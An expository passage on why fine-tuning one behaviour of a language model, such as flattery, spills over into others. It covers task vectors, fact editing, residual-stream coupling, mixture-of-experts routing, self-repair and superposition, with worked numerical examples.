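Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives the same result for classifiers, with an extra matrix because the outputs are probabilities and must add up to one. In its example with handwritten digits, a single training step on a "4", with a deliberately large step size, raised the probability the network gave to the label 4 when shown a "9", but hardly changed its predictions for a "0". The kernel reflects a resemblance between 4s and 9s that people also see, even though the training step didn't include a "9".

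Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the framework to language models. They hypothesize that it explains a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Because a language model produces a sequence rather than a single label, that analysis covers only the first token of the response.

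### Three cases with the same experts

To apply the formula to the three-weight network, suppose a developer wants to raise A's output from 1 to 2. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(a-2)^2$, so $g_A = a - 2 = -1$ at the start. The step size is 0.1.

In case (i), the developer trains only $w_1$. In case (ii), the developer trains $u$ as well. In case (iii), only $w_1$ changes, but B also reads half of expert 1's output from an earlier token, as attention allows, so $b = u w_2 + \tfrac12 u w_1$ and starts at 1.5. (The input at the earlier token is also 1.)

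| Case | Trained weights | First-order change in B | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | $w_1$ | $0.1 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$ | 1 → 1.1 | 1 → 1 |
| (ii) | $u$ and $w_1$ | $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1) = 0.1$ | 1 → 1.21 | 1 → 1.1 |
| (iii) | $w_1$ | $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ | 1 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 1.55 |

In case (i), B doesn't depend on $w_1$, so it doesn't change. In case (ii), A's output is sensitive to both $u$ and $w_1$, so each rises to 1.1 and A becomes $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$. The first-order estimate for A is 1.2, and the remaining 0.01 is the product of the two changes. B also changes, because its expert weight stays the same but multiplies a changed signal. In case (iii), the developer has frozen $u$, but B still changes because it takes the output of the expert under training as input.

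The expert weights are equally separate in all three cases, and $w_2$ never changes. An engineer who inspected only the experts could not tell which case applied.

### Weight disentanglement

Research on combining fine-tuned models has produced a formal definition of behavioral locality based on task vectors. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of a pre-trained model and $\theta_t^\star$ its weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, the task vector is $\tau_t = \theta_t^\star - \theta_0$. A developer can add several task vectors to one model, each multiplied by a strength $\alpha_t$, or subtract one to weaken the model's performance on that task.

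Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a network $f$ weight disentangled with respect to a set of task vectors if

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_t g_t(x;\,\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x),$$

where $g_t(x;\,\alpha_t\tau_t)=0$ for every input outside task $t$'s domain $D_t$, and $g_0(x)=0$ for every input inside any of the domains. On an input from task 1, only $g_1$ is left, so the output depends on $\tau_1$ and not on any other vector in the sum. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the output is that of the original model. The definition puts no limit on which weights each $\tau_t$ changes. It is also independent of quality, since a disentangled model can still do badly at every task.

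Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with a disentanglement error. For two tasks, they count how often the model with both vectors disagrees with the model that has only the relevant one:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\ \Pr_{x\sim D_t}\big[f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)\neq f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big].$$

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used CLIP, a family of models trained on images together with text, and eight image-classification tasks such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Subtracting a task vector from the smallest model cut average accuracy on the target task from 48.4 to 24.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell only from 63.4 to 60.7 percent. The method did not confine the task vectors to any cluster, so this is approximate behavioral locality without parameter locality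 in a real network. Part of the selectivity comes from the procedure, because they chose the strength of the subtraction so that the model kept 95 percent of its ImageNet performance, and ImageNet was the only control.

Adding all eight vectors gave the smallest model 76.5 percent of the accuracy that separately fine-tuned models reached, and the largest model 88.8 percent. Some of the shortfall came from interference, and some arose because the best common strength was usually below 1, so each vector was added at less than full strength.

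They then repeated the additions with networks of the same architecture that had started from random rather than pre-trained weights. The smallest of these still averaged 48.5 percent when fine-tuned on one task at a time, but adding the task vectors together gave 5.5 percent, about what the untrained network scored. Since only the starting weights differed, the behavioral locality must have come from pre-training and not from the architecture.

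The definition assumes that the tasks' domains do not overlap, an assumption that suits cars and satellite photographs better than behavioral traits. If a user posts a bad program and asks whether it is brilliant, that single input tests both flattery and skill at code, so no split of the inputs into $D_1$ and $D_2$ can separate the two traits.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

A developer who wants parameter locality has to choose $S$, and the natural choice is the place where the model stores what needs changing. Work on editing single facts has tested this idea most directly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a fact appears to be stored with where editing it works best.

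Causal Tracing is a method for locating a fact within a model. In one example, a model prompted for the city that contains the Space Needle assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the hidden vectors of a few adjacent layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore much of it presumably carry the fact.

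The study edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at nine different layers. It used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer by a rank-one update to raise the probability of a chosen false answer. The study measured success as the increase in that probability divided by the largest possible increase.

Edit success generally did not rise with the tracing effect at the edited layer, although it should if facts are best edited where they are stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at $-0.13$, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

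ROME's average score on this measure was above 96 percent at every layer but the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left ample variance for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing problem used the same noisy input as the tracing, a task of little practical use.

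Hase and colleagues explain this by proposing that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, an edit's success depends on how strongly the output responds to a change in that layer's weights, whereas tracing finds where information passes through during a run. A successful edit would then be poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. They tested only short English statements of fact in two models that are small and old by current standards, and they warn that results may differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

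The question remains open in more recent work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 paper led by Hase as showing that success at unlearning, too, is not causally related to targeting the weights that localization methods identify. It also notes that researchers have judged these methods circularly, by comparing them with each other, with no independent record of where the knowledge is. *LACUNA* provides such a record by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data.

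*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines another factor, how much internal structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the model's other knowledge. The study kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied only the model. More disentangled models gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention under all three algorithms tested. This agrees with the first-order formula, in which the cross-effect depends on what A and B have in common.

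### Side effects of editing facts

Knowledge editing is also a good test of premise 3, because the intended change is so narrow. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied editing methods to several models and measured what else changed. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 2.74 points after ten ROME edits and to nearly zero after a hundred. Each edit targeted an isolated fact and altered just one matrix in one layer. With RECT, another method that edits selected weights, accuracy fell by 8.37 points after ten edits, and the model failed almost completely after a hundred.

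The paper defines locality as the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original, so an unedited model would score 100. The results table gives it 15.5, so the table evidently counts correct answers instead. Scores after editing are therefore best compared with 15.5. A single ROME edit lowered the score to 3.0, and a single edit with AlphaEdit, a newer method, lowered it to 13.5.

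They explain the damage by the geometry of the hidden vectors. Activity inside a language model is very uneven: along some directions the vectors vary a great deal from input to input, and along others almost not at all. For direction $k$, they compare the change $c_k$ that an edit causes with the typical size of the activity there before the edit:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for that direction and $n$ the number of sample inputs. A shift of 0.01 is negligible along a direction where activity is typically around 10. Where it is typically around 0.001, the same shift is ten times the usual signal. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was about 128 million times the smallest. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion also grows in proportion to their number.

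This shows that a small edit can be large in relative terms, but not that it must do harm, since the quiet directions may not matter to the output. The supporting evidence is that larger $R_k$ correlated with worse performance on most measures for ROME and for MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. For AlphaEdit there was no significant relationship. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say their results do not rule out weight editing under careful constraints.

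AlphaEdit preserved the model's reasoning scores through a hundred edits in one set of tests, but it did worse in others. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), thousands of simultaneous edits with AlphaEdit or MEMIT substantially degraded performance on mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference. In *MedKIT* (2026), a test built on medical knowledge, edits with both methods spilled over to related facts and weakened general abilities. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and RECT lower scores on HumanEval, a programming test, so edits meant only to correct facts can also make a model worse at writing code.

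Newer methods do better, at least in tests by their own developers. *FisherEdit* penalizes changes according to Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's outputs depend on each weight. The edited model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), models edited with two older methods fell to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits, while a model edited with the paper's own method still performed close to the original after 500. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* reports that its method keeps nearly all of the model's general abilities after 10,000 edits. Together, these results make it unlikely that heavy side effects are inevitable.

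*FisherEdit*'s penalty also suggests why some methods succeed. It acts on $J_B$, the sensitivity of the model's other behavior to the edited weights. *KLOD* (2026) works on the outputs instead. It is meant to prevent each edit from slightly shifting the probabilities of other answers, since these shifts may add up over many edits. Both methods limit cross-effects directly, whereas older methods relied on the choice of edit location to limit them.

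### Small steps and frozen layers

Taking small training steps and freezing the layers that the behaviors share can each solve the problem, but only under certain conditions.

Small steps make each cross-effect smaller, but they shrink the intended change by the same factor. For single outputs, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a} \approx \frac{J_B M_S J_A^\top}{J_A M_S J_A^\top},$$

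and the step size has canceled out. In case (ii) the ratio at the start is one half. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, A moves to 1.0201 and B to 1.01, and the developer needs roughly ten times as many steps. Since $u$ and $w_1$ start equal and always receive the same update, both equal $\sqrt2$ when A reaches 2. B has then risen to about 1.41, whatever the step size.

Small steps help if the first-order cross-effect is zero and stays zero throughout training. The remaining effect at each step is then proportional to $\eta^2$, as Yi Ren shows, so the total shrinks with $\eta$ even though training takes more steps. If the first-order effect is zero only because terms cancel, it may not stay zero, because the sensitivities change with the weights. Interference may also stay low when a developer needs only a slight change. In the CLIP experiments, the disentanglement error was minimal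 close to the pre-trained weights and grew once the strengths exceeded 1.

Researchers have not settled how far from the starting point the first-order formula stays accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a linear problem governed by the tangent kernel, which would make cross-effects predictable. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that their CLIP models did not behave linearly, since accuracy on the individual tasks was significantly lower when they replaced the fine-tuned networks with linear approximations.

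In case (i), freezing the shared layers ($u$) fully protects B, because B then depends on nothing that the developer trains. But A improves less per step, reaching 1.1 instead of 1.21, and in a real network A may be unable to reach its target without changes upstream. Freezing fails in case (iii), where training $w_1$ until A reaches 2 raises B from 1.5 to 2 even though $u$ is frozen. So freezing is certain to work only if no path leads from the weights that training changes to B's output, and freezing what lies upstream of both behaviors removes only some of those paths. An expert that never runs on any token of B's inputs would meet this condition, provided that training doesn't change which tokens it receives.

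Some choices of which weights to train have improved behavioral locality in practice. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports that training only the attention modules keeps tasks disentangled over a wider range of strengths. Every task uses these modules, so the benefit can't come from giving each task a separate part of the network. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trains a sparse set of weights, and its selection also favors weights that are generic across tasks over weights specific to one. The lowest errors come from a method that targets the cross-effect directly. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) fine-tunes a linear approximation of the network and adds a penalty based on the curvature of the loss. In its experiments, the disentanglement error was consistently close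 to zero when the two tasks had equal strengths.

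## Coupling through the residual stream, attention and routing

Premise 3 means that no path leads from the weights changed by training one behavior to the output of any other. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, such paths are easy to list because every expert adds its output to the same residual stream.

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token at position $t$, and let $a_t^{\,j}$ and $m_t^{\,j}$ be the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers in block $j$. The residual stream that reaches the feed-forward sublayer of block $\ell$ is

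$$h_t^{\ell} = e_t + \sum_{j\le \ell} a_t^{\,j} + \sum_{j<\ell} m_t^{\,j}.$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate. If training changes one block 3 expert's contribution to the stream by a vector $\delta$, then $\delta$ becomes part of the sum at every later block, unless a layer in between writes its negative. Every later expert that runs at that position takes the whole sum, including $\delta$, as its input. $\delta$ can affect later computation through direct reading, normalization, attention and routing.

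### Direct reading

An expert's first matrix takes the dot product of each of its rows with the stream. If an earlier expert adds the vector $c\,u$ to the stream, the result for a row $w$ changes by $c\,(w\cdot u)$, ignoring normalization. The dot products $w\cdot u$ for all rows and output directions form the matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}W_{\mathrm{out}}$, the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they act like connections between two layers that may be many blocks apart.

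Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured such links in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carried a little over half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a series of values between the one it takes on a true statement and the one it takes on a matching false statement, and recorded how much each later component then contributed to the verdict. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the core's normal value, $0$ is the midpoint and $-1$ is the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of component $r$ was close to a straight line:

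$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures the strength of the coupling. It was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later components. The study selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so this fraction does not estimate the rate among components in general. The size of the slope had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the alignment between the core's output direction and the component's input weights, as expected if the components read the core's output directly. However, the alignment tracked the component's contribution in the undisturbed model about as well, so the correlation is not specific to the coupling.

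Several parts can also write along the same direction, and a later part receives only the sum of their contributions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint on fourteen small models, examined the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. At the depth where the separation was clearest, attention contributed more to this direction than the feed-forward sublayer did. One block later, the feed-forward output pushed the opposite way.

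### Normalization

Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside to keep their analysis linear, but normalization couples parts that would otherwise not interact. Before a sublayer uses the residual stream, the model divides its vector by a measure of the vector's size. In RMSNorm, a common variant, this measure is the root mean square of the coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length.

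If a residual stream has two coordinates, $(3, 4)$, its length is 5. Ignoring constant factors, normalization divides each coordinate by this length, so a component that reads only the first coordinate receives $3/5 = 0.60$. If an expert then raises the second coordinate to 7.2, the length becomes $\sqrt{9 + 51.84} = 7.8$, and the component receives $3/7.8 \approx 0.38$. Its input shrinks by more than a third, although the expert wrote nothing to the coordinate it reads.

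For a small change $\delta$, the result for a component that reads along $w$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{w\cdot\delta}{|x|} \;-\; \frac{(w\cdot x)(x\cdot\delta)}{|x|^3}.$$

The first term is direct reading, and the second is the effect of rescaling. Keeping an expert's output perpendicular to $w$ removes only the first term. To also remove the second for every component that gets some signal from the stream, the output must be perpendicular to the stream itself.

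Rescaling alone rarely changes which experts run, because it multiplies all the router's scores by the same factor and so preserves their order. Some designs add a fixed bias to each score, in which case the order can change. Rescaling does change the weights given to the chosen experts, because smaller scores produce a more even softmax.

### Attention

So far the change has stayed at one token. Attention moves it to others. At position $i$, an attention head adds

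$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,N(x_j)$$

to the stream, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from the earlier token and how it writes it to the later one. A change in $x_j$ therefore passes to every later position that gives $j$ some weight. The experts that run at the later position may be entirely different from the one that made the change, and they receive its effects anyway.

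A change can also alter the weights $A_{ij}$, because the head computes them from the streams at both positions. A softmax makes the weights add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the rest. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens equal scores, and therefore weights of 0.5 each. If an expert's output raises the first token's score by 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The second token now contributes just over half as much to the head's output as before, although nothing at that token has changed.

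Sending flattering and technical passages to different experts would therefore not stop one from influencing the other within a conversation. When a user praises their own program and then asks for corrections, the outputs of the experts that process the praise can reach the tokens of the corrected code.

### Routing

The router computes its scores from the same stream. If $h$ is the normalized hidden state and $P$ is the router's weight matrix, with one row per expert, the scores are $g = Ph$. A change $\delta$ in $h$ shifts the scores by $P\delta$, which can alter the choice of experts even if the router's weights stay the same.

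The choice of experts can also change abruptly. Suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring of three experts, and their scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Expert 2 then has a softmax weight of about 0.22. If a small earlier change in the residual stream lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2 at the same weight. The first-order formula for cross-effects misses this switch because a derivative treats the set of chosen experts as fixed.

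Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound on how far two tokens' router scores can differ. Collect the hidden states of many tokens, find the $r$ directions along which they are largest overall, and let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto those directions. Their Proposition 1 states that for any two of the tokens,

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\| \;+\; \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\|.$$

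The difference between two tokens' router scores is at most the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, times the most that the router can stretch those directions, plus a remainder. The proof splits $h_i - h_j$ into its parts inside and outside the main directions and applies the triangle inequality. When nearly all of the variation lies in the main directions, the remainder is negligible, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores.

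They checked this in the middle layer of five MoE models by comparing all pairs of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts. Pairs with close hidden states always had close scores, but so did some pairs with distant hidden states. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the bound and this check support only sufficiency.

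Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in an everyday sentence and in a piece of code. The model sent it to partly different experts in the two contexts, as the small models did with "bank". The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. The difference must have come from the surrounding text, which can affect a word's routing only through attention.

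The subject of a text poorly predicts which experts will run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts, enough to cover 80 percent of the routing. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60 percent, or three quarters of each list if the lists are equally long. One model's solutions to different problems overlapped about as much. Repeated solutions by one model to one problem overlapped far more, so whatever distinguishes one model's writing from another's affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did.

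A model can also use different experts when reading a prompt than when writing the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated identical experts while the model read them, but the activation patterns diverged once it began writing its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error by less than 10 percent on prompts, but substantially on text that included answers. Measurements at the end of a prompt, including those behind the "standing committees", may therefore miss experts that matter to the behavior.

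An earlier change that affects whether an expert runs is also likely to affect what the expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show why. When an expert processes a token, the gradients for its row in the router and for its own input weights are all scalar multiples of that token's hidden state, so over training both sets of weights build up from the same tokens. To test whether the experts use this shared direction, Ahrac and colleagues held OLMoE's routing fixed and removed the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs, one layer at a time. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a control direction drawn from the same experts' weights typically did.

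### How fine-tuning shifts expert use

The routing effect appears in fine-tuning runs. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) tuned Mixtral on programming tasks and OLMoE on medical guidelines. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product the model adds to them. In separate runs, they applied LoRA to the attention weights, the experts' feed-forward weights, or both. None of these runs trained the router, so any shift in the share of tokens each expert received had to come from changed hidden states.

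Expert use shifted in every run. Training attention alone changed it most, mainly in the first 4 and last 8 of Mixtral's 32 layers and the first 3 and last 5 of OLMoE's 16. Training only the feed-forward weights changed it least and spread the changes more evenly across layers. Wang, Li and Li suggest that altered attention changes the hidden states that reach the routers, and that the disturbance grows as it passes through later layers. Changed feed-forward outputs also enter the residual stream, so the two kinds of training differ in how much they affect routing, not in whether they do.

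These results cover two combinations of model and dataset, and the study did not measure whether any behavior changed along with the routing. Larger changes in routing need not mean larger cross-effects. In the task-vector experiments, for instance, attention-only training kept tasks better separated. The study does show that routing can change even when the router is frozen, so a developer who relies on an expert never running on a certain class of inputs has to check again after each round of training.

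### Compensation for a missing part

If later parts of the network did not respond to changes in earlier ones, removing an attention layer would lower the score of the model's top-ranked next token by exactly the amount that layer had contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured what each later layer then contributed to the score.

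When a layer was removed, the score of the preferred token fell by much less than that layer had contributed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. Later feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92 percent of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. No weights had changed, so the later layers' outputs must depend on the output of the removed layer.

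In the same experiments, however, the attention layers other than the one that compensated hardly changed their direct contributions to the output. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled, with each removal affecting only a few later ones. They add that the other layers may still depend on the removed layer's output, because the compensating layer may supply a substitute for it.

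Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads in several model families and to ordinary text. Compensation occurred widely but was incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that it sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it required no response from any later attention or feed-forward layer. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalization factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution, then

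$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\mathrm{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. The 2 percent change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30 percent of the compensation, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for no more than 4.5 percent in the cases they audited. The two studies removed different kinds of component and measured different outputs, so both figures may be right in their own settings.

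Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism would explain the rest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that one does: most of the later components they measured were already counteracting the core in the intact model, and removing the core only stops this. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in normal operation. As they weakened the core's signal and then reversed it, the neuron came to raise the margin, by as much as 3.9. Within the range of values that occur naturally, its response was linear, with no sign of a backup that switches on at a threshold.

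Direct reading does not seem to explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a set of attention heads with deleting only their direct contribution to the inputs of certain later heads. Backup heads increased their contribution after the full removal but not after the narrower deletion, so they must respond at least partly to changes that reach them through other components.

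Backup heads are a real example of parts that look unnecessary when researchers remove them one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage removing each one does, and tests whether eight known backup heads rank above the others. In the intact model, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, not far above chance. After researchers removed the three heads that these back up and ranked heads by how much their importance had grown, the figure rose to 94 percent.

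### Super experts

Compensation softens the effect of a change, but dependence across layers can magnify it. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a handful of experts in early layers produce far larger outputs than all the others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest peak output values were 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth was 63.5. The table shows the average test scores of four models before and after removing these "super experts", and after removing randomly chosen experts. DeepSeek-R1 took a separate, harder set of tests.

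| Model | Experts removed | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The damage was broad but uneven. Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4, while its score on easy science questions fell only from 79.5 to 76.1. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 8.7 to 59.9. DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its ability to reason, but its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so checking only how well it predicts ordinary text would have badly understated the harm.

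Su and colleagues found that the super experts add enormous values to the residual streams of a few tokens, and the residual sum carries these values through almost all later layers. Many attention heads place much of their attention on those tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the enormous values disappeared and the sinks collapsed. This disturbed how attention was spread over all the other tokens, even though every later layer kept its original weights.

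Super experts are extreme cases, and most experts are nothing like them. Removing a few randomly chosen experts made almost no difference to the average scores, as the last column of the table shows. But an average over general tests may hide a change in one narrow trait, and removing an expert is a much cruder change than fine-tuning it. The experiment shows that being separate is not enough to make an expert safe to change, though how much an ordinary expert affects the rest of the network remains unknown.

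### When the routes carry little

An expert has no effect through direct reading if it writes along a direction that no later part reads. Elhage and colleagues note that a single attention head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces. Keeping an expert's output out of every direction that later parts read is harder. In the models that Ahrac and colleagues trained, the stream has 1,024 dimensions, and each token passes through eight experts per layer (two of them shared). Each expert has 512 rows in just one of its input matrices, so a layer reads 4,096 directions for each token through these matrices alone. Unless training arranges those rows to leave a direction out, writing along any direction will affect what some of them read, though perhaps only weakly. The shortage of dimensions also pushes models toward superposition.

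Normalization matters little when the expert's output is short compared with the stream and roughly perpendicular to it. An output one tenth as long as the stream lengthens it by 10 percent if the two are parallel, but by only 0.5 percent if they are perpendicular.

Routing stays the same if the change adds an equal amount to every expert's score, or if it is too small to close the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. With a gap of 0.4, the same experts are chosen as long as every score moves by less than 0.2. Load balancing may help meet the first condition. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model, that it pushes the router to give all experts the same score along any direction that the hidden states share, and they find signs of this in gpt-oss-20b. This protects routing only against changes along a shared direction, and differences between tokens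 still determine which experts are chosen.

A token has little effect through attention if later tokens give it tiny softmax weights, though these are never exactly zero, and the last token of a text has no later tokens to affect. The output of an expert in the last block passes only through the final normalization and the output matrix, with no further attention or routing. When a model is writing an answer, however, it keeps adding tokens, and each new one can attend to everything before it, so a token that has had little effect so far may still affect the next sentence.

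## Superposed features and common upstream representations

The paths through a transformer determine which of its parts a change can reach. How much the change affects a behavior depends on which information in the hidden state the model uses to produce that behavior. Interpretability researchers often describe a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. A feature is a property such as "this text is in French" or "the user is hoping for praise". If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and, on a given input, strength $x_i$, the hidden state is $h=\sum_i x_i W_i$.

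Features can couple two traits through interference, where the traits depend on different features whose directions overlap, or through a common cause, where they depend on the same feature. The two look alike in the model's behavior, since training one trait changes the other in both cases, but a developer can do much more about interference than about a common cause.

Suppose flattery depends on the hidden state's dot product with $(1, 0)$, and coding skill on its dot product with $(0.2, 0.98)$. Both directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.2. If training adds one unit along the first direction, the dot product for flattery rises by 1 and the one for coding by 0.2. The developer can avoid this side effect by adding $(0.96, -0.196)$ instead, which is the first direction minus 0.2 times the second. The dot product for coding then doesn't change, and the one for flattery still rises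 by 0.96. In general, removing an overlap of $c$ this way reduces the intended effect by a fraction $c^2$.

If both traits read the same direction, $(1, 0)$, no change to this representation can correct one without moving the other. A change perpendicular to that direction affects neither trait, and any other change affects both. The developer would have to intervene later in the network, where the two traits use the feature differently, or find another feature that only one of them reads. If flattery responds to the shared feature with strength $\alpha$ and the other trait with strength $\beta$, a shift of $\Delta$ in the feature moves them by $\alpha\Delta$ and $\beta\Delta$. Geometry doesn't limit the size of $\beta$, so the other trait may move more than flattery does.

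### Why networks pack features together

Overlapping directions are a consequence of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. Their model compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$y = \max\big(W^\top h + b,\; 0\big).$$

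In "Toy Models of Superposition", a small network had to represent five features of varying importance in only two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

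Features arranged in a pentagon are easier to recover when they are rarely active. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighboring directions overlap by −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its two neighbors appear to have strength 0.31 and the remaining two −0.81. The final step sets the negative values to zero, and a negative bias $b$ can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also understates the active feature. Errors are harder to filter out when several features are active together. If each feature is active 10 percent of the time, independently of the rest, then an active feature is the only one active 66 percent of the time. If each is active half the time, this falls to 6 percent.

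Networks with thousands of dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalize to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model with equally important features, also finds that superposition can be partial, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

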